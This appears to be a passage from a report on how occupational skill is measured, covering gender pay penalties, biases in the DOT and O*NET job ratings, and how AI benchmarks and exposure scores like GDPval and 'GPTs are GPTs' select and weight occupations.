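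Leaving schooling out of a pay comparison could hide a penalty for work done by women. Suppose a women's job and a men's job need equal specialized training, but the women's job also needs extra schooling, for which employers normally pay $3 more an hour. If employers also pay $3 less an hour because women do the work, the two jobs pay the same. A comparison based on training alone would show equal pay for equal training and miss the $3 penalty.

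Tam answered that errors in the ratings could have produced the penalty England's group found. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides took their measures of job requirements from the DOT. If the DOT's analysts underrated women's work, both models would miss some of the penalty. By Gaskell's reasoning, if a union has lengthened an apprenticeship, a model that controls for training may also count the added time as a requirement of the work.

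Tam could also be right about the importance of training even if the difference is not purely a matter of free choice. *Socially Embedded Investments* (2012) models how people choose between jobs whose pay rises at different rates the longer they stay, and faster for more specialized skills. Someone who expects to leave soon gains less from a steep rise. But people make these choices with imperfect information, and the article connects the choices to the society people live in. A woman who avoids long training because she expects to do most of the child care is choosing partly in response to what others expect of her.

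### The pay penalty in recent American data

The link between women's share of an occupation and its pay was still there in 2024. *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch 2026) uses data from 1972 to 2024 from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Its 2015 to 2024 sample has about 573,000 observations of workers aged 25 to 64. Each additional percentage point in women's share of an occupation was associated with about 0.21 percent lower annual pay. Moving from an occupation with 25 percent women to one with 75 percent would mean a 10.75 percent drop in pay.

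The estimate was similar for women and men, at 0.22 and 0.20 percent per point, although the margin of error was wider for women. It was larger for college graduates, at 0.29 percent, than for other workers, at 0.15 percent. The overall relationship barely changed over the five decades, but it grew stronger for graduates and somewhat weaker for everyone else.

These figures adjust for education, age, race, location, weeks worked, weekly hours and the worker's own sex, but not for what people do in their jobs. Two workers with bachelor's degrees and 40-hour weeks count as comparable even if one supervises a power station and the other a reading room. The 10.75 percent is therefore a pay gap between similar workers in different occupations, and some of it may reflect differences in the work.

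Mandel (2018), in *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction*, shows why controlling for education still matters. In US data from 1960 to 2015, the raw link between the share of women in an occupation and its pay faded until it was no longer statistically significant. When Mandel controlled for education, the trend reversed. Women had been entering occupations that required more schooling and paid more, so comparing average pay alone concealed a growing penalty relative to education.

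Liepmann and Hegewisch add task content in the second half of their study. They compare care services (health, education and social assistance) with business services such as finance, insurance, law and consulting. They measure skill by combining O*NET ratings of how important an ability is and how much of it an occupation needs. Social skills include coordinating with others, negotiating, persuading and noticing how people react.

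| 2015 to 2024 | Care services | Business services |
|---|---|---|
| Women as a share of workers | 75.3% | 46.8% |
| Average annual pay, in 2023 dollars | about $62,200 | about $83,300 |
| Workers with four or more years of college | 58.5% | 55.7% |
| Social skills index | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive skills index | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Extra pay in occupations with a higher social skills index (by one standard deviation) | 2.3%, not statistically significant | 5.8% |

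Care workers had slightly more schooling than business services workers and were in occupations with higher ratings for social skills, yet on average they earned 25 percent less. Business services occupations had higher ratings for cognitive skills, which accounts for some of the gap. Liepmann and Hegewisch are most interested in why social skills seem to bring more pay in business services. They suggest that care benefits many people who don't pay for it. An aide who stops an infection from spreading also protects patients in other wards and saves the health system money, but her wages may not rise as a result. They also note that the quality of care is hard to measure, that care workers often have little bargaining power, and that employers may see such work as less demanding than it is.

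The difference between 2.3 and 5.8 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two estimates' margins of error overlap. The estimate for "other services", where about half the workers are women, was also 2.4 percent, much the same as for care. If social skills bring little extra pay there too, women's predominance in care can't be the whole explanation.

### Hours, working conditions and choices

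Hours explain only a little of the gap in these studies. Liepmann and Hegewisch found that adding controls for hours, weeks, age and education together reduced the estimated link by about a sixth. Levanon and colleagues used the hourly pay of full-time workers, so part-time work can't account for their findings. Neither study measured whether a job demands late nights or sudden schedule changes, for which some employers pay extra.

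Working conditions could explain more of the pay gap. Economists have long argued that employers must pay more to fill dangerous or unpleasant jobs and can pay less for jobs with benefits such as flexible hours or on-site child care. Levanon and colleagues account for conditions that stayed the same over the decades. Liepmann and Hegewisch don't account for working conditions in their main estimate, so extra pay for dangerous jobs done mostly by men could widen the gap they report.

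People who choose care work may also differ from others in ability or in what they want from a job. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2002) addresses part of this problem by following Americans over time and comparing what each person earned in care jobs, such as teaching, counseling and child care, with what they earned in other work. Care work paid both men and women less, even with adjustments for education, experience and many characteristics of the jobs. This method accounts for stable differences between people, but it would miss a change in someone's priorities, such as when a parent accepts lower pay to work near home.

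Pay can also fall without anyone misjudging the work. If employers keep women out of many occupations, more women compete for the remaining jobs, which holds pay down. Institutions can offset such pressures. *Women's Wages in Women's Work* compares the United States and Canada in 1988 and reports a relatively large pay penalty for American women in female-dominated occupations, but a generally small and statistically insignificant one for Canadian women. It examines the role of unions and of jobs in sectors such as health and education. Unless women's jobs were unusually demanding in Canada, similar tasks earned different relative pay in the two countries.

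The cause of a pay gap matters for whether the gap counts as undervaluation, but less for whether pay is a good measure of skill. Crowding, danger money, flexible hours and weak bargaining power would each make pay a poor measure. A researcher can safely infer skill from pay only if training and other job demands explain the whole gap, as Tam argued specialized training does.

### Why pay cannot reveal its own errors

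Each of these tests needs a measure of skill that doesn't come from pay. In a hypothetical case, two jobs are equally demanding, but one is done mostly by men at $30 an hour and the other mostly by women at $24, and the whole $6 difference is due to undervaluation. A researcher with an independent measure of task content would give both jobs the same skill score and find an unexplained gap of $6.

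Now suppose the researcher defines skill as average pay. The jobs get skill scores of 30 and 24. Each job pays exactly what its score predicts, so the unexplained gap is zero. It would also be zero if the true penalty were $1 or $15, and a larger survey would not change this. If undervaluation lowers a job's pay, it lowers the job's skill score by the same amount, so this method counts undervaluation as a lack of skill.

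Defining skill by schooling avoids this circularity, because a pay cut doesn't change anyone's schooling. But a subtler version can return when researchers check a new skill measure by how well it predicts pay. A measure that scored the women's job lower would predict pay for the two invented jobs better than one that scored them equally, so researchers who chose the measure with the better fit would choose the biased one.

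### Counting lost work in dollars

Suppose employers eliminate 10,000 posts in each of the two invented jobs. The losses are equal by headcount, but a measure weighted by wages shows $300,000 of lost pay per hour of work in the men's job and $240,000 in the women's. The women's loss looks 20 percent smaller only because of the discount on their pay. If a government divided a retraining budget in proportion to lost wages, displaced men would get about 56 percent of it and displaced women 44 percent.

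Wage weights are reasonable for questions about output. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services at market prices, and wages are a large part of what many of them cost. An estimate of how much of the national wage bill AI could save should count the $30 job more heavily, since automating an hour of it saves more. But if the $24 workers are undervalued and produce as much as the $30 workers, their lost wages understate what customers or patients would lose when the work stops. One example is a nursing aide whose infection control protects patients in the next ward.

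The harm from job loss depends on how many people lose work, how long they are out of work and what they have to live on. Lost wages are part of that. The worker on $30 an hour loses more dollars than the worker on $24, but both lose their whole wage. Economists often assume that an extra dollar means more to a poorer person. If its importance is inversely proportional to income, a dollar matters 1.25 times as much at $24 an hour as at $30. The women's $240,000 loss is then equivalent to $300,000, which makes the two losses equal again. If the lower-paid workers also have less in savings, their loss could be worse.

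### How GDPval chose its occupations

OpenAI used wages to decide which work to examine in its test GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, are based on the work of experienced professionals. Other professionals compare an AI model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay). An occupation counted as mostly digital if OpenAI's GPT-4o classified at least 60 percent of its O*NET tasks, weighted by their ratings, as digital.

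Using total wages favors large occupations as well as well-paid ones, so the list is less exclusive than "economically valuable" might suggest. Registered nurses have the second-largest total, $323 billion. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) also lists customer service representatives, order clerks, and medical secretaries and administrative assistants (the O*NET heading that covers medical receptionists).

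The division into sectors has more visible effects than differences in pay. Medical secretaries ranked fifth in health care with total wages of about $38 billion, but an occupation that size would have missed the list in professional services, where the fifth occupation had about $109 billion. Concierges qualified in real estate with $1.8 billion. Undervaluation would exclude an occupation only if it fell just short of fifth place in its sector. The digital test is a much larger barrier because it removes work that is mainly physical, such as cooking and cleaning, regardless of pay.

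Patwardhan and colleagues also use wages to put a dollar value on each task, multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The average task takes an expert seven hours. At the pay of the two invented jobs, equally difficult seven-hour tasks would be worth $210 and $168. These values don't affect how often an AI model's work beats the expert's. The published part of the test contains five tasks for each occupation, so order clerks count as much as general managers in a simple average.

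The test also leaves out work that depends on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. It may cover medical secretaries, for example, but not the calls in which they judge how soon a patient needs a doctor. This limitation affects well-paid professions too. OpenAI says it plans to add more occupations and more interactive tasks.

The selection was unchanged in the 2026 conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. OpenAI continues to use the test, GDPval, in its economic research. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, December 2026) reported that larger gains on GDPval went with faster growth in business use of OpenAI's most capable models. Choosing work by its total wages makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to use the 44 occupations as a list of the workers most at risk.

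A newer test is even less representative of the workforce as a whole. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to build a test of the best AI models around shares of GDP or official lists of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they chose fields such as chip design, law, finance and software engineering, and intentionally left out government, real estate and insurance. This selection is even less suited to measuring harm, because a field can produce little AI revenue and still employ many people whose jobs AI changes.

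OpenAI has also published figures that count jobs instead of dollars. *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* covers more than 900 occupations and 99.7 percent of US employment. It puts 18 percent of jobs at relatively higher risk of automation in the short term and another 24 percent in a group where employment may decline. Each job has the same weight in these shares whatever it pays, though particular jobs could still be misclassified.

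### Measuring expertise from words

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson measure what jobs demand without using pay or schooling. They score the tasks in government job descriptions by their wording. They assume that people use common words for things most of them understand and rarer words for specialized knowledge, so a task described in technical vocabulary gets a higher expertise score than one described in everyday language. They consider pay only afterwards, as something the scores may help explain. An occupation can therefore have high expertise and low pay, which would be impossible if expertise were ranked by wages.

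Autor and Thompson use the scores to study which tasks automation removed from jobs. If a job loses its simplest tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise. Pay then tends to rise, but fewer people qualify and employment falls. If a job loses its most expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment tends to grow while pay falls. They compare two occupations in which computers took over routine work. Accounting clerks became fewer and their pay rose, while inventory clerks became more numerous and their pay fell.

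Their findings expose another weakness of wage totals. Suppose the $24 job from the earlier example employs 10,000 people, and automation removes its simplest tasks. Employers keep 8,000 workers and raise their pay to $30. The wage bill is $240,000 an hour both before and after the change, so a measure based only on total wages shows no loss even though 2,000 people have lost their jobs.

The expertise scores can also miss skill because they depend on how someone described the work. A receptionist's triage can't raise her job's score if the description mentions only answering telephones, and a trade that attributed linking to inborn talent might have described it without any technical terms to score.

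## How job databases rate what workers do

US government job descriptions like those Autor and Thompson scored, and the accompanying ratings, came from the DOT until the late 1990s and have come from O*NET since. The government collected the two sets of data in very different ways. In 1980 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published a detailed review of the DOT that included a test for bias against women's jobs.

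### From the factory floor to the DOT

To write a DOT entry, government analysts visited workplaces, watched people work and filled in a form called a job analysis schedule for each job. They then combined the forms for similar jobs into one definition and rated it. Cain checked these steps for the 1977 fourth edition on the committee's behalf in *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

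The choice of workplaces favored factories. Of the 1,950 workplaces with usable records, 67 percent were in manufacturing, which had 8 percent of American workplaces and 32 percent of employment. Retail trade and services each employed about 20 percent of workers but supplied only 4 and 7 percent of these workplaces. Analysts relied heavily on the previous edition when deciding what to study, and many thought almost exclusively about production jobs.

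This probably affected how the DOT divided work into occupations, because analysts tended to turn each job they studied into a separate occupation. Processing, machine trades and bench work made up about 60 percent of the DOT's 12,099 main titles but employed only about 12 percent of workers. Clerical and sales jobs had 8 percent of the titles and 25 percent of the workers, and service jobs had 4 percent and 16 percent. Cain doesn't treat this as proof of bias, since factory jobs may differ from one another more than office jobs do, and nobody had studied how much they differ.

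Many definitions also rested on little evidence. In a sample of 307 titles, 11 percent had no evidence newer than the third edition of 1965, and another 29 percent depended on a single job analysis. Analysts didn't have to write a full description if a job resembled an existing entry, and some wrote only "same as third edition". Cain suspected that this rule encouraged them to see resemblances. An analyst could visit a workplace and still leave an outdated description almost unchanged.

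However, about 70 percent of the forms for non-manufacturing jobs met the department's own standards, slightly more than the 65 percent for manufacturing jobs. Analysts neglected office and service work mainly by visiting too few of its workplaces.

### How analysts rated complexity

The Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) rated the complexity of each occupation's work with data, people and things, using lower numbers for more complex work. Analysts also rated the general education and specific training a job needed, along with its aptitudes, temperaments, physical demands and working conditions. The Department of Labor had developed the scales in the 1950s using a sample of mostly manufacturing occupations. On the scale for people, 63 percent of occupations got the rating for the least complex work, so the scale couldn't distinguish among most of them.

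The department put too much trust in an early check of its ratings. In 1955, eight analysts rated jobs from written descriptions, and eight others rated similar jobs after watching them being done. For ten aptitudes, the two groups' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.90. The department concluded that analysts could work from descriptions alone, and it produced most of the third edition's ratings that way. But the two groups could have agreed because they made the same mistakes. The same study also compared the ratings with scores on an aptitude test and found a poor match. According to Cain, the people who designed the third edition's ratings ignored that result.

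For the 1980 review, experienced analysts at seven field centers rated 24 job descriptions, and Cain estimated the reliability of their ratings. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ratings differed only because the jobs did. A lower figure means that more of the variation came from who did the rating or which of two descriptions that person read. These are the strictest of three sets of estimates:

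| What analysts rated | Service jobs | Manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of work with data | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Complexity of work with people | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Complexity of work with things | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Language needed | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics needed | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Specific training time | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Strength needed | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Every rating except strength was less reliable for service jobs. The gap was widest for complexity with people, which is central to much service work. A service job's rating therefore depended more on chance. Low reliability alone doesn't show that service jobs were undervalued, because analysts who disagree at random will overrate some jobs and underrate others.

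Training ratings had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 with measures of an occupation's prestige, and several researchers suspected that analysts had rated social standing while believing they were rating job requirements. Cain also gives the opposite interpretation, that people may respect an occupation because it is demanding, in which case accurate ratings would also follow prestige. Surgery would score high under either interpretation, so a job like linking, which takes a long time to learn but has modest standing, would be a better test. An analyst influenced by prestige would rate its training too low.

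There is some evidence of a halo effect, in which an analyst's overall impression of a job affects the separate ratings. For the third edition, different analysts rated different traits, and a statistical analysis found 11 distinct dimensions in their ratings. For the fourth, one analyst rated everything about a job, and Cain found only six. Nearly half of what the ratings had in common came from a single dimension, which Cain calls substantive complexity. An analyst who thought a job was simple could have rated its other traits lower as a result. The two editions covered different mixes of occupations, though, which could explain part of the change.

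### Nursery teachers and dog pound attendants

The most public complaint about the DOT came from the University of Wisconsin's extension service. *Women's Work: Up From .878* (Witt and Naherny, 1975) reviewed how the third edition treated traditionally female occupations. The three digits in the subtitle were a DOT code's ratings for data, people and things, and 8 was the bottom of each scale.

Some ratings in the third edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles are hard to defend. It rated nursery school teachers and practical nurses as having minimal or no significant relationship to data, people or things, and gave dog pound attendants a higher rating for complexity. It also rated typists as having no significant relationship to things, although they worked at a machine all day, and gave a higher rating to the mostly male workers who tended typesetting machines. Cain thought a few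 such cases were enough to justify the charge of sex bias in that edition.

The department responded by dropping the "no significant relationship" category from the fourth edition and assigning new scores to the jobs that had been in it. To find out how this affected women, Cain used a government survey from April 1971 covering 60,441 people in the labor force. Each person's job had both a third-edition and a fourth-edition code, so any difference between the two sets of ratings came from the DOT, not from changes in the people or their jobs.

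More than 90 percent of the scores hadn't changed, apart from those that had to change when the category disappeared. The one important difference was that women's jobs moved up substantially in the ratings for work with things. Typing went from level 8 to level 2, "operating-controlling", and many other jobs with office machines moved in the same way. Under the fourth edition's ratings, the average woman in clerical or sales work did more complex work with things than the average man.

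After these changes, men's and women's jobs had similar ratings overall. Average ratings for work with data differed by about half a point, and those for work with people and things differed by less. Men's jobs were rated slightly more complex, but Cain thought the differences were no larger than the known segregation of men and women into different occupations would produce. Ratings of general education were almost identical (3.14 for men's jobs and 3.20 for women's), and ratings of specific training were 4.70 for men's jobs and 4.14 for women's. Cain concluded that the fourth edition's ratings for data, people and things, unlike the third's, did not undervalue the kind of work women did, and that researchers could use them to compare men's and women's jobs "without undue distortion".

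This correction counts in the DOT's favor, and a fair account of the dog pound attendants example would include it. It shows that a government database can fix a biased rating within one edition. Studies that used the fourth edition's complexity ratings therefore did not necessarily repeat the third edition's worst errors.

But Cain also warned that no one could definitively judge whether the ratings were fair without an outside standard of complexity to compare them with. If women's jobs were harder on average than men's, similar average ratings would undervalue them, and if they were easier, the ratings would overvalue them. Cain thought it unlikely that women's jobs were easier, because men and women had similar average education and worked in jobs of similar average prestige. Prestige is weak evidence, since researchers suspected that it had distorted the DOT's training ratings.

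Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, because a generous rating for one large group of women could have offset a low rating for another. The correction consisted largely of recognizing that typists operate machines, which was much the same credit for machine work that Braverman objected to in the census. It helped typists but did little for nursery teachers, who work mostly with children.

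### What O*NET changed

O*NET also began with data from analysts, but *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* describes how the database has since been updated with surveys of workers and occupation experts. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that about 200 occupations are updated each year. At that pace, updating all of the more than 900 occupations would take between four and five years.

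O*NET samples workers far more systematically than the DOT did. According to the statement supporting its survey for 2024 to 2027, staff start from a list of roughly 18 million American workplaces. They group 30 to 50 occupations found in similar industries, such as carpenters and plumbers, and draw a random sample of workplaces likely to employ them. Workers at those sites then fill in questionnaires. Staff contact large workplaces more often than small ones, but they use targets for region, industry and business size to keep the final sample close to the real workforce.

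A sample for an occupation has to come from industries and workplace sizes that cover at least half of its workers. To test whether half was enough, staff recalculated the results for 18 occupations with at least 80 percent coverage as if they had covered only 50 percent. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the test couldn't show whether including the workers missed by even the wider samples would have changed them.

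Each O*NET rating is based on a small number of responses. The program aims for 20 completed copies of each of three questionnaires per occupation and may stop recruiting once it expects at least 15. With 20 respondents, one person's answer changes a simple percentage by five points. If an occupation combines receptionists with medical secretaries and ward clerks, its sample might include only a handful of receptionists. O*NET's staff acknowledge that they design the data to distinguish between occupations, not necessarily to capture subtle differences between jobs in different industries.

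Workers also receive a list of tasks for their occupation. They mark which ones are part of their job and rate how important each is and how often they do it. They can add tasks that the list leaves out, so a receptionist could write in her triage. But one person's addition doesn't by itself change the published list, and most people will probably rate only the tasks already listed.

Asking workers about their jobs avoids relying on an analyst who thinks a nursery teacher's work has nothing to do with people. However, workers can be slow to claim skill for themselves, as Bradley's women hosiery workers were. A questionnaire about specific activities may avoid some of this modesty, but only for the skills it covers.

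Trained analysts still rate the abilities each occupation needs, using written information about the job. A National Academies review found that their rating scales had hardly changed since O*NET's prototype and caused problems for people using the data. Part of the difficulty is finding examples that suit every occupation. O*NET's scale for understanding speech has used understanding a television commercial as an example of a low level and understanding a lecture on advanced physics as a high one. An analyst has to decide where between them to place a receptionist who is trying to tell from a frightened caller's account whether the caller needs an ambulance.

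When workers are hard to find, O*NET uses occupation experts instead. They must have at least one year's experience of doing the job and five years of doing, teaching or supervising it. According to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020), the program can use this method only if one or more professional or trade associations represent the occupation well. O*NET increasingly uses experts because fewer workplaces and workers respond to its survey. Cain had warned that trade associations, which exist partly to promote an occupation, tend to describe an ideal job and may exaggerate its requirements. If O*NET's experts do the same, occupations with strong associations could gain an advantage over those without them. No comparison of the two methods here shows whether that advantage exists or how large it is.

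Some workers have no full O*NET profile because they belong to leftover categories such as "therapists, all other". These gaps don't seem to affect women disproportionately. Hsiung (2022), in *Gender-Typed Skill Co-Occurrence and Occupational Sex Segregation*, matched O*NET to survey data from 2011 to 2015 and had to drop 27 occupations, most of them leftover categories and nearly all because O*NET lacked data on them. The dropped occupations contained about 1.4 percent of the survey sample, and 44 percent of those workers were women, compared with about 49 percent of the whole sample.

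### The few tests for gender bias

Few researchers have tested O*NET for gender bias as Cain tested the DOT. Many use its ratings to study men's and women's work without testing the ratings themselves. Hsiung, for instance, takes the ratings as given to explain why professional occupations with more women tend to require more physical strength. The reason is that nurses, therapists and teachers of young children do work that combines strength with helping and caring. It is mildly encouraging that O*NET records this strength at all, because strength isn't part of the popular image of those jobs.

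Hsiung also points out that O*NET has no measures of intuition, perceptiveness or imagination, which psychologists have found that people associate with women. It does measure mathematics, critical thinking and judgment, which people associate with men. A missing measure doesn't necessarily lead to a low rating, because a job that requires perceptiveness may score well on a related item. But O*NET could describe a job that depends on mathematics more fully than an equally demanding job that depends on perceptiveness.

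The closest thing to a direct test is *Paper on gender bias in the EurOccupations database* (de Ruijter, de Ruijter and Jacobs, 2009), which examined a European database's list of about 1,500 occupations and, in more detail, 160 key ones. Experts from employers' groups, unions, training bodies and universities had rated the key occupations. To try to prevent bias, the database's designers had given every key occupation 10 to 12 specific tasks, because women's jobs often get vaguer descriptions, and had included competencies usually associated with women.

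The data still divided men's work into finer categories than women's. The six countries with usable data had 49 male-dominated key occupations and 37 female-dominated ones. Female-dominated occupations averaged about 2.6 million workers, compared with about 1.8 million for male-dominated ones. Some gap in the number of occupations is expected because women made up 44 percent of the workforce, but the larger average size of female-dominated occupations fits the pattern of grouping women's work under broad headings.

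In France, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom, experts thought that people became competent more quickly in female-dominated occupations, even when the jobs required similar schooling. In the United Kingdom, male-dominated jobs averaged just above the step for six months to a year on the rating scale, and female-dominated jobs averaged three to six months. Experts in most countries also rated male-dominated jobs higher for physical effort. But male- and female-dominated jobs did not differ significantly in required schooling, number of subordinates or mental effort.

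de Ruijter and colleagues warn against firm conclusions because they knew the share of women only for broad groups of occupations. There is also the problem that Cain had. Women's jobs may really have taken less time to learn, or the experts may have overlooked part of the learning, as people in the hosiery trade did when they called linkers born to the work. To decide between them, someone would have to time how long new workers take to become competent, as the Board of Trade's working party did in 1946.

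### Four skill levels for every job in the world

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, goes a step further than O*NET and assigns skill levels to groups of occupations. Its current classification, ISCO-08, has four:

- **Level 1:** simple, routine physical or manual tasks. Office cleaners and kitchen assistants are examples.
- **Level 2:** operating machines or vehicles, repairing equipment, and handling, ordering and storing information. This level includes secretaries, sewing machinists, bus drivers and building electricians.
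- **Level 3:** complex technical and practical tasks that need extensive knowledge of a specialized field, as in the work of laboratory technicians and legal secretaries.
- **Level 4:** complex problem-solving, decisions and creative work based on extensive theoretical knowledge. Doctors, engineers and secondary school teachers are at this level.

The ILO sets an occupation's skill level by considering the nature of the work, the usual schooling, and the training or experience someone needs on the job, with the most weight on the nature of the work. In practice, it assigns levels mainly to the ten broadest groups in its classification, so an occupation usually gets its level from its group. Clerical workers, service and sales workers, skilled farm workers, craft workers and machine operators are all at level 2.

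Such a broad level leaves little room for the disputes of the clothing and hosiery trades. All sewing machinists have the same level, no matter who does the work, and so do linkers and knitters if both count as machine operators. The classification can't underrate a job relative to another at the same level, but it also can't show that one is harder to learn. A job that falls on the wrong side of a boundary may be rated a whole level lower. ISCO-08 puts medical secretaries at level 3, because they need specialized knowledge of medical terms and procedures, and medical receptionists at level 2, while O*NET puts both under one heading. A study that used ISCO-08 and counted jobs above level 2 as skilled would include medical secretaries but exclude medical receptionists, even though a receptionist may decide how soon a patient sees the doctor.

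### Job evaluation and the skills it misses

Employers use their own version of these ratings, called job evaluation, to set pay. A typical plan lists factors such as knowledge, responsibility, effort and working conditions. Evaluators give each job points for each factor, and jobs with similar totals get similar pay.

Steinberg (1990), in *Social Construction of Skill*, argues that job evaluation instruments themselves favor male-dominated occupations and reflect the balance of power between men and women at work. For example, if a job evaluation plan has no factor for calming distressed people, even a fair evaluator can't give a job points for it.

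The number of points available for each factor also affects how jobs rank. A plan might offer up to 100 points for managing budgets and staff and up to 20 for dealing with distressed people. An office supervisor who gets half the points for the first factor and none for the second would score 50. A ward receptionist who manages no budget or staff but gets every point for the second would score 20. If the plan offered 60 points for each factor, the supervisor would score 30 and the receptionist 60. The ranking reverses even though the jobs are the same, and neither set of weights is neutral. Employers have often chosen weights that reproduce their existing pay scales, which brings back the circularity of using pay to measure skill.

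Steinberg credits the comparable worth movement, which campaigned for equal pay for different jobs of equal value, with exposing these biases and developing ways to correct them. Changing the weights given to factors does partly replace one set of preferences with another, as an employer could object. Adding missing factors is less open to this objection, because evaluators can check whether receptionists deal with distressed people before anyone decides how many points this deserves.

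New Zealand's Department of Labour published a tool for this kind of checking in 2009. A team led by Anne Junor, an Australian researcher, developed it and called it Spotlight. It doesn't set pay. It helps managers and workers to find and name skills that job descriptions often leave out, especially in service work. There are nine, in three groups:

- **Shaping awareness:** sensing what is happening in a situation, monitoring and guiding people's reactions, and judging the effects of an action.
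- **Interacting and relating:** negotiating boundaries, communicating in words and without them, and connecting across cultures.
- **Coordinating:** putting one's own activities in order, fitting them in with other people's, and keeping work going or restoring it after a disruption.

Each skill has five levels: becoming familiar with it, doing it fluently without much thought, solving problems, sharing solutions, and building a system that others can use. The levels describe what people learn through practice, so they don't depend on certificates. A new receptionist might need a script to recognize an urgent call. An experienced one might hear the urgency in a caller's breathing while she watches the waiting room, and another might redesign how the medical practice handles such calls.

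This approach addresses Green's point that experts can make complex work look easy. But it could also tempt evaluators to credit a job for the talents of the person who holds it. The receptionist's redesign of the system counts as job skill only if the practice needs or expects it. Spotlight's designers built it to find overlooked skills, so an employer who used it only for women's jobs would unfairly raise their ratings relative to men's. Electricians and drivers also coordinate their work with other people's and judge situations, so a fair comparison would apply the tool to them too.

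### Whether the proposed AI indices would find this work

Putka and colleagues proposed 16 AI indices for O*NET in June 2026, and four of them come closest to what Spotlight looks for. These four concern the helping and extra effort that O*NET doesn't list, such as volunteering to mentor junior staff. Industrial psychologists call this "contextual performance". Under the proposal, large language models (LLMs) would list these behaviors for each occupation, then rate how far AI could automate each one or help people with it.

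These four indices would probably cover a receptionist who helps a new colleague through a difficult morning, but they might not cover her triage. Triage is a core task because her practice expects her to do it every day, but the indices for core tasks would start from an O*NET list that leaves it out, so it could be missing from both sets. Care work carries a similar risk, because an LLM might list reassuring a confused patient as extra helpfulness when it is a required part of a nursing aide's job.

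Some of the other indices could pick up the missing skill indirectly. One would measure whether AI has the level of knowledge an occupation needs, using O*NET's existing knowledge ratings. If receptionists had triage in mind when they rated how much medical knowledge their job takes, those ratings would reflect it. Several indices would use an LLM to judge an occupation as a whole, because scoring tasks separately can miss how they depend on one another. That suits a job in which someone answers the telephone while watching a waiting room, but the LLM would still be working from the occupation's official description and task list.

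Two more proposals would use job advertisements, which can show differences between employers that don't appear in a single O*NET entry. Putka and colleagues doubt that advertisements describe work reliably, and would use only those with the features of a sound job description. But a clear and detailed advertisement can still be wrong about the job, as when British medical practices advertise the receptionist's post as non-clinical.

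LLMs might list work that the old analysts missed. They are trained on a great deal of writing about work that never got into O*NET, possibly including studies of receptionists, so one might add triage without being prompted. But they are also trained on many advertisements and stereotypes, and nobody can say in advance which would influence the lists more. Researchers could compare a sample of the lists with what observers see in real workplaces.

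Putka and colleagues' evaluation plan doesn't include such observation. They would run several LLMs several times and measure how consistent the ratings are. They would then check whether the indices relate to one another as theory predicts, and whether they agree with earlier AI measures and, in some cases, with independent experts. Consistency is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In 1955, the DOT analysts' ratings agreed closely with one another but poorly with test scores. LLMs trained on much of the same text could likewise agree with one another while missing the same things. Agreement with earlier measures would add little evidence, since most of those measures also use O*NET.

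The outline also lacks a comparison between men's and women's occupations, which would be easy to add. O*NET's staff could average each index by the share of women in an occupation, then check how the averages change after adding the lists of contextual behavior, much as Cain compared two editions of the DOT for the same 60,441 people. They would still need an outside standard to interpret the result, and someone would have to observe the work to provide it. A few dozen occupations might be enough to start with, chosen in pairs that O*NET rates alike, where mostly men do one job and mostly women do the other.

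## Calculating an AI exposure score from job descriptions

Most AI exposure scores are weighted averages. Researchers break an occupation into tasks, score each task for how much AI could speed it up or perform it, and multiply each score by the task's share of the work. The sum is the occupation's exposure:

exposure = (share of task 1 × score of task 1) + (share of task 2 × score of task 2) + …

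The tasks' shares of working time add up to 1. If tasks that take 60 percent of the time score 1 and the rest score 0, the exposure score is 0.6. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use this formula in *Who Counts as Exposed?* and warn that the result is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate.

None of the indices below uses O*NET's preparation bands or the ILO's skill levels as an input, so old judgments about skill can affect these indices only through the list of tasks, the shares, the scores or the grouping of jobs into occupations.

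### Half the time at the same quality

The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by researchers at OpenAI. For each task, they asked whether an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. There were three main answers:

- No, or hardly: the task scores 0.
- Yes, with the LLM alone, through a program such as ChatGPT: the task scores 1.
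- Yes, but only with extra software built around the LLM: the task scores 0.5.

The half point reflects the extra investment the software would need. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can show how much credit such a task deserves today. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a lower measure that gives these tasks no credit and an upper measure that gives them full credit. In GPT-4's ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on the lower measure, 0.34 on the middle and 0.55 on the upper.

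The human raters mainly scored O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are general actions that several occupations can share, while GPT-4 scored 19,265 tasks, each paired with its occupation. Both rated about 15 percent of tasks as ones where an LLM alone could halve the time, but they often chose different tasks. They agreed on whether a task belonged in this group 81 percent of the time, compared with roughly 75 percent if each had picked about 15 percent of tasks at random. The correlation between their choices was only 0.22. Agreement was much better for whole occupations on the middle measure, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

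The study's most quoted result is that about 80 percent of American workers are in occupations where at least 10 percent of tasks are exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations where at least half are exposed.

### Abilities, patents and a survey of Polish workers

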